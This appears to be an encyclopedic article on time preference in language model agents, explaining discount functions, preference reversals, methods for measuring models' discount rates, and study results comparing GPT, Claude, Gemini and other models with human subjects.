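# Time preference and discounting in language model agents

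## Discounting, patience and time consistency

Time preference is how much the value an agent places on an outcome depends on when it occurs. Economists study it as intertemporal choice and psychologists as delay discounting, mostly in people but also in pigeons. The same questions arise for software that makes choices with delayed results.

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, like those behind chatbots. A language model agent is such a model run in a loop, where it repeatedly acts through tools and observes the results. Suppose a small firm has put an agent in charge of its unpaid invoices, and a customer who disputes a bill offers to settle for $100 today or $120 in ten days. The agent can read the correspondence and check the firm's bank balance, and then it must send one reply. If it takes the $100, how large would the later payment have had to be for it to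 wait?

A discount function can describe how an agent chooses between rewards at different times. For each delay, it gives the weight that converts a future reward into its present value. Suppose an agent is offered $100 now or $120 in ten days. If its weight at ten days is 0.8, the $120 has a present value of $96, so the agent takes the $100. The $96 is also the agent's indifference point, the immediate amount that it values exactly as much as the delayed one. The agent doesn't need to do any arithmetic, because the function is a summary of its choices, which researchers estimate by asking many such questions.

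### Three discount functions

The oldest form is exponential. An amount A that arrives after a delay of D periods has the present value

V = A × δ^D

where δ, the discount factor, is the weight kept per period of delay. A δ close to 1 means a patient agent. The discount rate ρ is the speed at which value falls, so it runs the other way: δ = 1 / (1 + ρ). A δ of 0.98 per day corresponds to a rate of about 2% per day, which sounds mild until one compounds it, since $1,000 a year away is then worth about 63 cents. (Reinforcement learning algorithms weight later rewards by the same formula, but their training discount factor, γ, is a setting of the training and not a preference of the model.)

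Paul Samuelson introduced this form in 1937, in a short article mainly about how to measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from an outcome. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson considered choices over time only as a means to that end. Samuelson wrote the weight as e^(−πt), which is δ^t with δ = e^(−π), and thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such a sum. Economists adopted the model almost at once. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute this largely to its simplicity and its likeness to compound interest, not to evidence that people behave this way.

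People mostly don't discount the future at a constant rate. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked subjects how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. At the one-month rate, the ten-year answer would have been more than ten quadrillion dollars.

Hyperbolic discounting allows the rate to fall:

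V = A / (1 + k × D)

Here k is the hyperbolic discount rate, per day, and a larger k means less patience. Seen from today, a reward must grow by a proportion k / (1 + k × D) to make up for one extra day of waiting after a delay of D days. With k = 0.05, that is 5% for the first day, 2.5% for a day added after twenty days and 1.25% for one added after sixty. In 1975 the psychologist George Ainslie proposed the simpler hyperbola 1/D, which gives an immediate reward infinite weight. Frederick and colleagues credit the form 1 / (1 + k × D) to Richard Herrnstein (1981) and James Mazur (1987).

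Falling rates like Thaler's may also arise because people discount more per month when the interval is short. Daniel Read measured discounting over a two-year interval and over the three eight-month intervals that make it up. The three short intervals had about equal rates, so there was no sign that rates fall as an interval moves further into the future, but together they produced more discounting than the single long one. Read's result is a reason to be careful with any study that infers hyperbolic discounting only from lower rates over longer delays.

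The third function, quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ discounting, keeps the exponential and adds a penalty for not being immediate:

V = A if D = 0, and V = β × δ^D × A if D > 0

The factor β, which is below 1, represents present bias. E. S. Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to study how generations care for one another, and Jon Elster applied it to individuals in 1979. It became standard in behavioural economics after *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) used it to analyse how people save.

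The parameter β lowers the weight of all future rewards by the same proportion, while δ lowers it further with each period of delay. The textbook chapter *Present bias* works through an agent with β = 0.75 and δ = 0.9, who gives rewards delayed by one, two and eight periods weights of 0.675, 0.61 and 0.32. An exponential agent with the same δ gives them weights of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.43. The whole proportional difference arises in the first period, and after that both agents' weights fall by 10% per period. Compared with an exponential agent whose δ is 0.75, the present-biased agent gives a reward less weight after one period (0.675 against 0.75) but more than three times as much after eight (0.32 against 0.10). Which of these two is more patient therefore depends on the delay. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, concludes that a low δ predicts short-sighted choices in general but does not by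 itself predict giving in to temptation. Predicting that requires a discount function under which preferences can change as time passes.

### The same choice at two distances

The customer's offer shows how such a change happens. An agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.05 per day values the $120 in ten days at 120 / (1 + 0.5) = $80, so it prefers $100 now.

If both payments are pushed back by sixty days, the choice is between $100 in 60 days and $120 in 70 days. The smaller sum is then worth 100 / (1 + 3) = $25 and the larger one 120 / (1 + 3.5) = $26.67, so the agent now prefers to wait, even though the payments are still ten days apart and the premium is still $20. This is called a preference reversal, because the agent chooses the larger, later reward when both are distant and the smaller, sooner one when that becomes immediate. The switch comes when the $100 is thirty days away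 and both offers are worth $40.

An exponential agent cannot reverse its preference in this way. With δ = 0.98 per day, $120 in ten days is worth $98.05, so this agent also takes the $100. Adding sixty days to both delays reduces the values to $29.76 for the $100 and $29.17 for the $120, and the agent still chooses the $100. The extra delay multiplies both values by 0.98^60, so the larger one stays larger. However far off the two payments are, an exponential agent waits for the $120 only if 120 × δ^10 exceeds 100, which requires a δ above about 0.982.

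The β-δ agent does switch its preference. With β = 0.7 and δ = 1, it values any future sum at 70% of its face value, however long the delay. The $120 in ten days is therefore worth $84, less than $100 now. If both payments are delayed by sixty days, β applies to both, so they are worth $70 and $84 and the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. It keeps that preference until the day the $100 becomes available, when it switches to taking the $100.

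| Discount function | $100 now | $120 in 10 days | $100 in 60 days | $120 in 70 days | Switches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | $100 | $80 | $25 | $26.67 | Yes, 30 days before the $100 is due |
| Exponential, δ = 0.98 | $100 | $98.05 | $29.76 | $29.17 | No |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 1 | $100 | $84 | $70 | $84 | Yes, when the $100 is immediate |

Researchers have found reversals of this kind in people and pigeons. A typical human subject prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow.

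### Plans that the planner abandons

A reversal matters most to an agent that plans. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who divides a fixed stock of goods over a period of time, choosing the division that looks best today but remaining free to change it later. Strotz concluded that the person generally won't stick to the plan, even if everything turns out exactly as expected. Abandoning a plan in this way, without having learned anything new, is called dynamic inconsistency.

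For example, an agent has $240 to spend on computing over three days, and each doubling of a day's spending brings the same extra benefit. The best plan then divides the money in proportion to the discount weights. For β = 0.7 and δ = 1, the weights are 1, 0.7 and 0.7, so on the first day the agent plans to spend $100, then $70, then $70. It spends the $100. On the second day, $140 is left, but the second day now has weight 1 and the third has 0.7. The best division is therefore $82 and $58 instead of $70 each, although neither the budget nor the task has changed.

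In Strotz's account, this happens because the discount depends on distance from the present and not on the calendar. Someone may look forward to champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, a reason that carries the same weight in March as in August. If they discount the date because it is far off, its weight changes as it approaches. Strotz proved that people will keep to their plans only if the weight falls by a constant proportion per unit of time, which is exponential discounting, and called this "the harmony case". Under a constant rate, 1957 has the same importance relative to 1958 whether the person is deciding in 1956 or 1957, so a decision between them made in 1956 still stands a year later.

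Exponential discounting makes an agent time consistent only if the agent applies the same discount function at every date, as Frederick and colleagues point out. Suppose the invoice agent can take $100 immediately or $120 in ten days. On Monday it uses δ = 0.99, which makes the $120 worth $108.53 to it, so it plans to wait for the larger sum whenever the customer makes the offer. On Tuesday it uses δ = 0.97, which makes the $120 worth $88.49, so it takes the $100 and abandons its plan, even though its discounting is exponential on both days. For a language model, whose answers may depend on the wording of a prompt, a changing discount factor is at least as plausible a source of inconsistency as hyperbolic discounting.

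Strotz did not regard the person who revises the plan as irrational. The new plan is better by today's weights, and it would be odd to follow yesterday's plan merely because it was made yesterday. But a rational agent must foresee the revision, and it then has two options. It can precommit, by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money earlier. The other option is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that one's later self would carry out. In the computing example, a precommitting agent would lock $70 into each of the last two days. A consistent planner would still spend $100 on the first day (a peculiarity of that benefit function), but it would expect to spend $82 and then $58 on the last two.

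The β-δ formula shows why precommitment works. Laibson considered an asset whose owner must start the sale one period before the money arrives. When the owner decides whether to sell, spending the proceeds and keeping them are both in the future. β multiplies the value of both options, so it cancels out and only δ affects the choice. In the invoice case, an agent with β = 0.7 that has to commit even one day ahead compares $70 with $84 and chooses to wait for the larger sum.

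There is less evidence on how many people foresee their own preference reversals. Economists call people who expect no change in their preferences naive and people who predict the change correctly sophisticated. The best evidence that Frederick and colleagues found is an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, who let one group of executive students set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty of 1% per day for lateness. The students could have set all three deadlines at the end of the semester without penalty and still submitted papers earlier. Many chose earlier deadlines, but few spaced them evenly, and those who did not did worse in the course than students with evenly spaced deadlines. The students seem to have been partly sophisticated, expecting a self-control problem but underestimating it.

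Precommitment also prevents an agent from responding to unforeseeable changes in its tastes and opportunities. Strotz thought this was why precommitment was not more common.

### Reasons to prefer sooner that are not time preference

So far, the discount function has covered every reason a later reward counts for less. Frederick and colleagues call all of these reasons together "time discounting". They reserve "time preference" for one of them, the preference for having the same satisfaction sooner, often called pure time preference. An agent that takes $100 today may do so for other reasons and have no pure time preference.

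The most obvious alternative is that the $120 may never come. Suppose there is a constant chance h each day that the customer goes bankrupt and pays nothing. The chance that the offer survives D days is (1 − h)^D, so the expected value of the delayed payment is

A × (1 − h)^D

This is the exponential formula with δ = 1 − h. At a 2% daily risk, $120 in ten days has an expected value of $98.05, the same as for the exponential agent above, so even a perfectly patient agent would take the $100. When impatience and risk are both present, their discount factors multiply, so a δ of 0.99 and a 1% daily risk give a combined factor of 0.9801 per day. Choices between dated rewards reveal only this product. However many are observed, they cannot distinguish an impatient agent from a patient one that expects a constant risk of loss, unless the experimenter can also vary the risk or find out what the agent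 believes about it.

If the agent doesn't know how large the risk is, the curve changes shape. If the possible daily risks follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low risks are more likely than high ones, averaging the survival probability over that distribution gives exactly 1 / (1 + k × D), the hyperbola. With k = 0.05, a perfectly patient agent that is unsure how risky its customer is would therefore choose $100 now over $120 in ten days, but $120 in 70 days over $100 in 60, like the hyperbolic agent in the table.

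But the agent would not abandon its plan. If the customer is still in business on day 60, that is evidence of reliability, and the expected risk has dropped from 5% to 1.25% per day. The $120 in ten days is now worth $106.67, so the agent waits as it said it would. When questioned on a single day, this agent gives the same answers as a dynamically inconsistent one. Telling them apart requires a second round of questions after the sixty days have passed. Most of the evidence for reversals in humans comes from questions asked on one day, and Frederick and colleagues warn that it is an assumption that people who give such answers would change their minds over time.

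Telling subjects that the payment is certain may not help much, since they may not be able to believe it. Risk seems to matter a good deal. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered people 100 Dutch florins now or 110 in a month, and 82% took the money now. When both payments were changed to 50% chances, only 39% chose the immediate one. One reading is that much of the immediate payment's appeal was that it alone felt certain.

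Interest is another reason to want money early. An agent that can invest the $100 should compare $120 with what the $100 would grow to by then. Interest hardly matters for the invoice, because at 4% a year $100 grows by about 11 cents in ten days, and matching the $120 would take a return of 1.84% per day. It matters more over longer periods. In theory, an agent that can borrow and lend freely at one rate should take whichever payment is worth more at that rate, however impatient it is, and borrow if it wants to spend sooner. We could then infer the market's interest rate from its choices about money, but not its time preference.

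People's choices don't match market interest rates. The US military once offered departing staff either a lump sum or yearly payments. The two were worth the same at a discount rate of about 17.5%, when the interest rate was 7%. Over half of the officers and more than 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. Some may have had debts or no access to credit, but it is hard to explain so many people's choices by interest alone.

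The last alternative is that the later money may be worth less to its owner. Cheung gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow. This person may dislike waiting, or may just get little from a second apple. The same goes for dollars. If the value of money rises with its square root, $120 is worth only 9.5% more than $100. An agent with δ = 0.985 per day would wait for the $120 if it valued dollars one for one (their present value is about $103), but with square-root value it takes the $100. A researcher who assumed that value is proportional to money would conclude that the agent's δ was below 0.982, and would judge it less patient than it is. Expected wealth and inflation can also make an agent look less patient than it is, because an extra $100 is worth less to someone who will be richer by then, and less to anyone once prices have risen.

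Researchers still disagree about how large this correction should be. Cheung describes two methods that give different results. When researchers estimate the utility curve from people's choices between gambles, it bends strongly and the estimated discount rates fall a lot, but when they estimate it from choices over time, it is nearly straight and the rates barely change.

Experiments tend to mix all of these reasons. In 1989 Uri Benzion, Amnon Rapoport and Joseph Yagil asked people to imagine that a "financially solid" institute owed them money they had earned but was "temporarily short of funds", and to name the later sum that would make up for the wait. The answers implied annual discount rates between 9% and 60%. The respondents had lived through three-digit inflation, could have earned interest while they waited, might well have expected to be richer later, and had been told that the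 payer was short of funds. Frederick and colleagues think these reasons could explain the answers completely, without any pure time preference.

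## How a discount rate is measured from choices

Researchers measure a language model's discount rate much as they measure a person's. They have the model choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, look for the amounts at which its choice switches, and fit a discount function to those amounts. The result measures time discounting in the broad sense, not pure time preference.

### From choices to a curve

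The first step is to write pairs of rewards, one sooner and one later. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) set the sooner reward at 1,000 units of a made-up currency, due in one month. The later reward came after one of nine further delays, from one to 36 months, and its amount was 1,000 compounded at one of seven yearly interest rates, from 5% to 200%. With a twelve-month delay, the later reward was therefore 1,050 at the lowest rate and 3,000 at the highest. Combining the delays and rates gave 63 pairs. Because even the sooner reward is a month away, present bias does not affect the estimate.

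A language model's answers are partly random, so one answer per pair of options isn't enough. Goli and Singh collected 100 answers per pair from GPT-3.5 and ten from GPT-4 (both OpenAI models from 2023) in each of 22 languages. They started a new conversation for every answer so that no choice could influence the next.

Researchers can narrow down a person's point of indifference by finding where their choice switches from the sooner sum to the later one. *How to measure time preferences* gives the example of someone who prefers $10 now to $11 in a year, but prefers $12 in a year to $10 now. This person must value $10 now the same as some amount between $11 and $12 in a year, and researchers use the midpoint, $11.50, for convenience. The main alternative is matching, in which researchers ask people for the amount directly, as Thaler did.

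Researchers repeat this at several delays to see the shape of the discount function. In *An exploration of relationships between associative and non-associative measures of inhibition*, people chose between £1,000 later and a smaller sum now, at five delays from a week to two years. The immediate sum rose from £5 until the person took it in one round, and fell from £1,000 until the person preferred to wait in another. The experimenters averaged the two switching points, which should cancel any tendency to stick with the previous answer, and then fitted a hyperbola.

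Suppose the invoice agent is indifferent between $90 now and $100 in 10 days, between $78 now and $100 in 30 days, and between $52 now and $100 in 90 days. Rearranging the hyperbolic formula gives

k = (A / V − 1) / D

so the three points imply a k of 0.011, 0.009 and 0.010. The least-squares fit is about 0.010, which predicts $91, $77 and $53. An exponential curve does worse, since the same points imply a daily δ of 0.9895, 0.9918 and 0.9928, and no single value fits them all. With only one delay, both functions would have fitted perfectly.

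### The Kirby questionnaire

A shorter method assumes the hyperbola from the start and only estimates k. Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, introduced a questionnaire with 27 choices between $11–$80 today and $25–$85 after a week to six months. One item offers $34 today or $50 in 30 days. A respondent who is indifferent between them has

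k = (50 / 34 − 1) / 30 = 0.0157

Anyone who takes the $34 therefore has a higher k than this, and anyone who waits has a lower one. The 27 items cover nine levels of k, each about two and a half times the one before. Every level has one item with a small later reward, one with a medium and one with a large, because people tend to discount large sums less. These are the nine medium items:

| Today | Later | k at indifference |
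|---|---|---|
| $54 | $55 in 117 days | 0.00016 |
| $47 | $50 in 160 days | 0.0004 |
| $54 | $60 in 111 days | 0.001 |
| $49 | $60 in 89 days | 0.0025 |
| $40 | $55 in 62 days | 0.006 |
| $34 | $50 in 30 days | 0.016 |
| $27 | $50 in 21 days | 0.041 |
| $25 | $60 in 14 days | 0.10 |
| $20 | $55 in 7 days | 0.25 |

Someone who waits on the last three items and takes the money today on the other six has a k between 0.016 and 0.041. The *Protocol* in the PhenX Toolkit, a collection of standard measures for health research, estimates k as the geometric mean of these bounds, √(0.016 × 0.041), or about 0.026. If the answers don't switch at a single point, the scorer picks the k that agrees with the most answers. The share that agrees is the consistency score. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the questionnaire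 to several models and report a consistency score of 93% for Claude and Gemini, which corresponds to 25 of the 27 answers.

The questionnaire cannot measure a k below 0.00016 or above 0.25. The lower limit matters more for models. Even the lowest-paying items return about 5.8% a year for waiting, so an agent that discounts at a market interest rate of 4% and an agent that doesn't discount at all both choose the delayed reward on all 27 items and score 0.00016.

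Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried a second method, in which they adjusted the reward in each item until the model's choice flipped. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, the questionnaire had given a k of 0.0025, while the flip points gave a median of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076. When the model reasoned before answering, only ten of the 27 items had a flip point, compared with 26 before, because it would take the immediate money even when the later reward was twenty times as large. Items without a flip point have no k and are left out of the average. The mean therefore fell to 0.043, and without the number of items behind it, a reader could mistake the drop for greater patience.

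### Price lists

In a price list, the respondent chooses between two options in each row. One option stays the same while the other improves from row to row, and the respondent's indifference point lies between the row where they switch and the row before it. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a list that offers either $6 in one week or a sum between $3 and $7 now. If x is the lowest immediate sum that the respondent prefers to the $6, their annual discount rate is (6 / x)^52 − 1.

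This measure is very coarse because it compounds a weekly choice over a year. A person who first switches at $6.00 gets an annual rate of 0%. Someone who switches one row earlier, at $5.75, gets 814%, and someone who switches another 25 cents lower, at $5.50, gets about 9,100%.

With a model, researchers can ask about each row separately and many times. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, asked models to choose between a sum from $0 to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. They drew 100 answers for each of 217 combinations of sum and delay, and defined the switching point as the immediate sum that the model takes half the time. If a model takes $850 now in 70 of 100 answers and $800 now in 40, its switching point is about $817. Ross and colleagues then fitted a hyperbola to these points by nonlinear regression.

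The models first took a test of whether they could do the task. To pass, a model had to prefer some money later to no money now, and had to accept an immediate sum that did not rise as the delay grew. Six of the nine models, all from 2023 or early 2024, failed. Four of those six, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, preferred $0 now to some positive sum later.

Another version covers the whole list with a single answer. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) had models return only the number, from 1 to 8, of the question at which they would first switch to the later reward. This takes little compute, but it hides inconsistency, since a model that would have switched back and forth still has to name one question. The list also limits the result, in this case to a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95.

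### Noisy choices

Both people and models sometimes answer the same question differently. The logit model allows for this by treating each choice as a matter of chance, with odds that depend on the difference in present value:

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_later − V_sooner) / μ))

The noise parameter μ is in dollars here. Suppose an agent with k = 0.01 chooses between $34 now and $50 in 30 days. The later reward has a present value of $38.46, which is $4.46 more than the sooner one. With μ close to zero the agent almost always waits, with μ = $2 it waits 90% of the time, and with μ = $10 it waits only 61% of the time. When the two present values are equal, the agent waits 50% of the time whatever μ is, so μ does not change the indifference point.

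Goli and Singh use a variant in which the odds depend on the ratio of the two present values, so doubling both amounts doesn't change the odds. They estimate the discount rate and the noise together by searching for the pair of values that makes the observed answers most probable. *TestBED* (2026), a toolkit for designing experiments, uses a Bayesian method that starts with a probability distribution over k, centred on about 0.014 per day, and another over the noise, and updates both after each answer. The starting distribution over k looks reasonable for people, but with few answers it would pull the estimate for a very patient model upwards.

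Ignoring noise in the choices can distort k badly. Suppose an experimenter offers $100 in 30 days against $50, $60, $70, $80, $90 or $100 now, and infers the switching row from the number of immediate choices. An agent that flips a coin on every row has no time preference, but it takes the immediate money three times on average. The experimenter would read three immediate choices as a switch between $70 and $80, which gives k = 0.011, close to the 0.013 that human control subjects score on Kirby's questionnaire.

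Noise also biases the estimate for a patient agent, though less severely. With k = 0.001, the agent values the delayed $100 at about $97, so without noise it waits on every row except the last, and the experimenter estimates k at 0.0018. With μ = $20, it takes the immediate money on 1.7 rows on average instead of one, because it can wrongly take the money on five rows but wrongly wait on only one. Two immediate choices give an estimate of 0.0059. Noise pulls the estimate towards the middle of the list, so it makes patient agents look impatient and very impatient ones look patient. Fitting μ as well as k reduces this error, as does using the 50% switching point if it lies within the list and there are enough answers to locate it.

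A fitted discount rate k is meaningful only if the model's choices respond to the offer, and software will return a k even if they don't. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward about equally often whether the interest rate was 5% or 200%, so Goli and Singh estimated no discount rate for it. Newer models can fail this check too. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) plots each model's fitted chance of waiting against the delay and the percentage premium. The chance should rise with the premium and fall with the delay, but for most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, it doesn't follow this pattern.

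### A summary that assumes no curve

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) use an area-equivalent indifference multiplier, which estimates how many times larger a later reward must be before the model is indifferent between it and an earlier one. This measure doesn't require choosing a discount function. They tested eight multipliers (1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100) at twelve delays from one hour to ten years. They also scaled each pair of amounts by eight different factors to separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of particular dollar amounts.

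At each delay they take the share of answers that choose the money now, q, at each multiplier, and average it over a logarithmic scale. Each multiplier counts for the stretch of the scale that lies nearest to it, with width w:

log m* = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₈q₈

Suppose that at a delay of one year the model always takes the money now up to a multiplier of 1.5 and always waits from 2 upwards. The multiplier m* is then √(1.5 × 2) = 1.73, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If the model instead takes the money now in half of its answers at a multiplier of 5, which is inconsistent with waiting at 2, m* rises to 2.59. A method that looks for a single switching row would not give a clear result in this second case.

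At any one delay, m* can be converted into the other measures. A multiplier of 1.73 at one year corresponds to k = 0.73 / 365 = 0.002 if the model discounts hyperbolically and to a daily δ of 0.9985 if it discounts exponentially. The value of m* depends on the grid. It cannot exceed 100, even for a model that never waits, and it is imprecise for impatient models because the grid has no multipliers between 10 and 100. It is also misleading for a model that chooses at random, which gets a multiplier of 10 at every delay.

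### Design choices peculiar to models

Models often favour whichever option comes first, so Goli and Singh put the sooner reward first in half of the prompts and second in the other half. This balances the bias but doesn't remove it. A model that always picks the first option will choose the sooner reward exactly half the time at every amount and delay, so its averages look like those of a model that chooses at random. Comparing the results for each order distinguishes the two, and for some models the effect of order is large.

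Experimenters must also decide how to read the answer. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so an experimenter with access to those probabilities can compare "A" with "B" directly, without repeated sampling. Otherwise, the model writes a reply and a program extracts the choice. Mráz and Shenk combined the two methods in one experiment. If their program couldn't identify the choice, they compared the average log probability per token of the two candidate answers, so that a longer answer was not at a disadvantage. Written replies are closer to what a user would see. They are also the practical option when the model reasons first, because the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it happens to write.

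Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1 the model draws from its own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most probable token. For a one-token answer, the temperature multiplies the μ of the logit model and doesn't change k. A 60% chance of waiting at temperature 1 becomes 69% at 0.5 and 100% at 0. The experimenter therefore sets part of a model's noise, and noise estimates from different temperatures aren't comparable. Ross and colleagues and Goli and Singh used temperature 1. Mráz and Shenk used 0, so their shares reflect variation across the eight scale factors, not across repeated answers. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with random sampling.

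Experimenters also decide whether the model may reason before it chooses. Goli and Singh tested GPT-4 with an instruction to answer only "(1)" or "(2)" and with an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning made it more patient, though in other models it has had the opposite effect. Goli and Singh point out that reasoning can work like priming, because a model that has just written about uncertainty or lost investment returns then chooses with that text in its context. Asking people to explain themselves can also change their choices, so a fair comparison with human data requires giving people and models the same instruction.

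Studies also differ in whose choice they ask the model to make. Goli and Singh told the model to assume it was a survey participant. Mráz and Shenk wrote as a user who has an offer and wants to know what to choose. Mazyaki and colleagues tried a range of roles, including a human, an AI assistant and a finance minister. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 made gambling choices differently when playing an elderly person than when advising one. A measured discount rate therefore applies to a model in a particular role, and a rate measured on a simulated survey participant may be a poor guide to the advice the same model gives.

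Finally, the test may have been in the model's training data. Kirby's items are online with the k for each, and many textbooks describe the classic experiments. Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the original studies, but they could not rule out that some answers were memorized.

### Imaginary money and imaginary waiting

The main objection to all of these methods is that the model receives no money, has no use for it, and doesn't live through the delay. Models sometimes output a similar objection. Goli and Singh found that GPT's reply to the survey might be a refusal on the grounds that a language model has no preferences, so they wrote its first reply themselves, a sentence agreeing to choose.

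People might choose differently when rewards are hypothetical than when they are real. To address this, Kirby, Petry and Bickel gave each participant a one-in-six chance of receiving one of the rewards they had chosen. Later research, which both the PhenX Toolkit and *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors* cite, found that people discount real and hypothetical rewards at similar rates. This finding doesn't carry over to models. People who answer a hypothetical question have waited for money and spent it before, and researchers could check their answers against choices with real payments, but there is no obvious way to pay a model.

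A discount function summarises the choices a model makes or recommends, and it need not describe what the model wants or whether it experiences anything like impatience. The invoice agent's answer to the customer determines whether the firm receives $100 today or $120 in ten days. Similarly, when a user asks whether to take a lump sum or wait, the money and the delay are real for the user.

Anyone who replies this way gives up any claim about pure time preference, and the reply works only if questionnaire answers predict choices in use. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments assume this. One can test this assumption by measuring an agent's k with a questionnaire, giving the same agent a real settlement to negotiate, with the correspondence and the bank balance in view, and checking whether it waits when its k implies it should.

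## How patient models are when offered money now or later

Researchers mostly found language models less patient than people in 2023 and 2024, but more patient in 2026. The models changed in between, but so did the questions, and the studies compared the models with different groups of people, whose discount rates differ widely.

### Early models

Goli and Singh found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were very impatient. Across 63 pairs of rewards and 22 languages, GPT-3.5 chose the larger, later reward in 22% of its answers and GPT-4 in 16%, even though some offers paid 200% a year for waiting.

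GPT-3.5 ignored the size of the premium. Goli and Singh describe its preference as lexicographic, meaning it ranks options by date and uses the amounts only to break ties. By that rule it should never have chosen the later reward, but it made many mistakes. When both rewards came on the same date, it picked the larger one only 74% of the time. A model that always prefers the earlier date and errs this often would choose the later reward about as often as GPT-3.5 did.

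GPT-4 did respond to the premium, so it has a measurable discount rate. With rewards in the made-up currency, its estimated rate was about 170% to 220% a year. When Goli and Singh offered dollars in English, the rate was 119%, which makes $100 in a year worth $46 today. The human studies they cite found rates between 4% and 30% for dollars. For Danish kroner, GPT-4's rate was 129%, compared with 25% and 28% in two studies of Danes.

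GPT-4 became more patient when it explained its choices. It chose the later reward 34.5% of the time, and its estimated discount rate in the made-up currency fell to between 120% and 150%. In its explanations, GPT-4 mentioned risk and uncertainty more often as the delay grew, although no payment was described as risky in the questions. If the explanations reflect what drove the choices, part of the measured discount rate compensates for the risk of not being paid.

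GPT-4's patience also varied with the language of the question. It chose to wait in 29% of its answers in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. Some economists argue that people save more if their language, like German or Mandarin, lets them use the present tense for future events. GPT-4 showed a small difference in the same direction, with discount rates of 172–195% in such languages and 195–221% in the others.

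In the same year, GPT-3.5 looked patient and orderly on a different task. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had it divide 100 points between a payment today and a payment in one month. A point was worth a different amount of money at each date, and these amounts changed from task to task. GPT-3.5 completed 100 runs of 25 tasks each, and a representative sample of Americans was given the same tasks.

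The first test was whether the 25 choices in a run could all come from one stable preference. Someone contradicts themselves by picking division A when B was affordable, and elsewhere picking B when A would have cost less. The consistency score is 1 if there are no contradictions, and a score of 0.95 means that they disappear when savings of up to 5% are ignored. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.997 and the human subjects 0.985. The test is demanding, since 99.9% of simulated subjects who chose at random contradicted themselves.

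Chen and colleagues estimated the weight on today's payment, where 0.5 means that both dates count equally. The weight was 0.504 for GPT-3.5 and 0.513 for people, so GPT-3.5 was slightly more patient on this task. Dividing the weight on next month by the weight on today gives a monthly discount factor δ of 0.984 for GPT-3.5 and 0.949 for people, which correspond to annual discount rates of about 21% and 87%.

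This result depended on the wording. When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit of money instead of money per point, GPT-3.5's consistency score fell to 0.884 and it almost stopped responding to prices. When they listed eleven possible divisions and asked for the best, the score was 0.908. People's scores fell too, but by less. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 falls back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the wording is unfamiliar.

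Ross and colleagues found steep discounting again in 2024, using questions based on a 1991 experiment by Howard Rachlin, Andres Raineri and David Cross. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed their competence test, and all three discounted $1,000 more steeply than the people in the 1991 experiment.

### Newer models

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of economic decision-making, measured the patience of 16 models, the newest from November 2025. The prompt asked the model to choose for a user between $100 right now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain its choice. The later sums rose in small steps, for example from $101 to $120 at one year. The researchers asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the trials.

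Each model's choices were used to find the annual interest rate that fitted them best, and a reliability score measures how closely the choices follow that rate. In a separate test of competence, the prompt stated the user's interest rate, and the models that took the test applied it correctly in at least 94% of cases.

The best-fitting rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 was at 4.9% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 5.3%. Fourteen of the 16 models were between 3.8% and 7.5%, which is roughly what savings and investments return. These models are most likely comparing the offer with what the user could earn on the $100. As the first section explained, a rate measured this way reflects the market more than time preference.

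Gemini 3 Pro Preview was an exception among the new models, with a discount rate of 11.3% overall and 24.8% for a delay of one month. In one of 20 answers it took $100 now over $105 in a month, explaining that $5 does not make up for the bother of keeping track of a future payment. Fish and colleagues think this kind of bother may explain why many models had their highest rate at one month. Over such a short delay, a small fixed amount added for the bother raises the annual rate a lot. At 9% a year, Gemini's rate over five years, an extra 75 cents would make up for waiting a month for $100. Adding about $1.30 for the bother gives the extra $2.09 that Gemini required.

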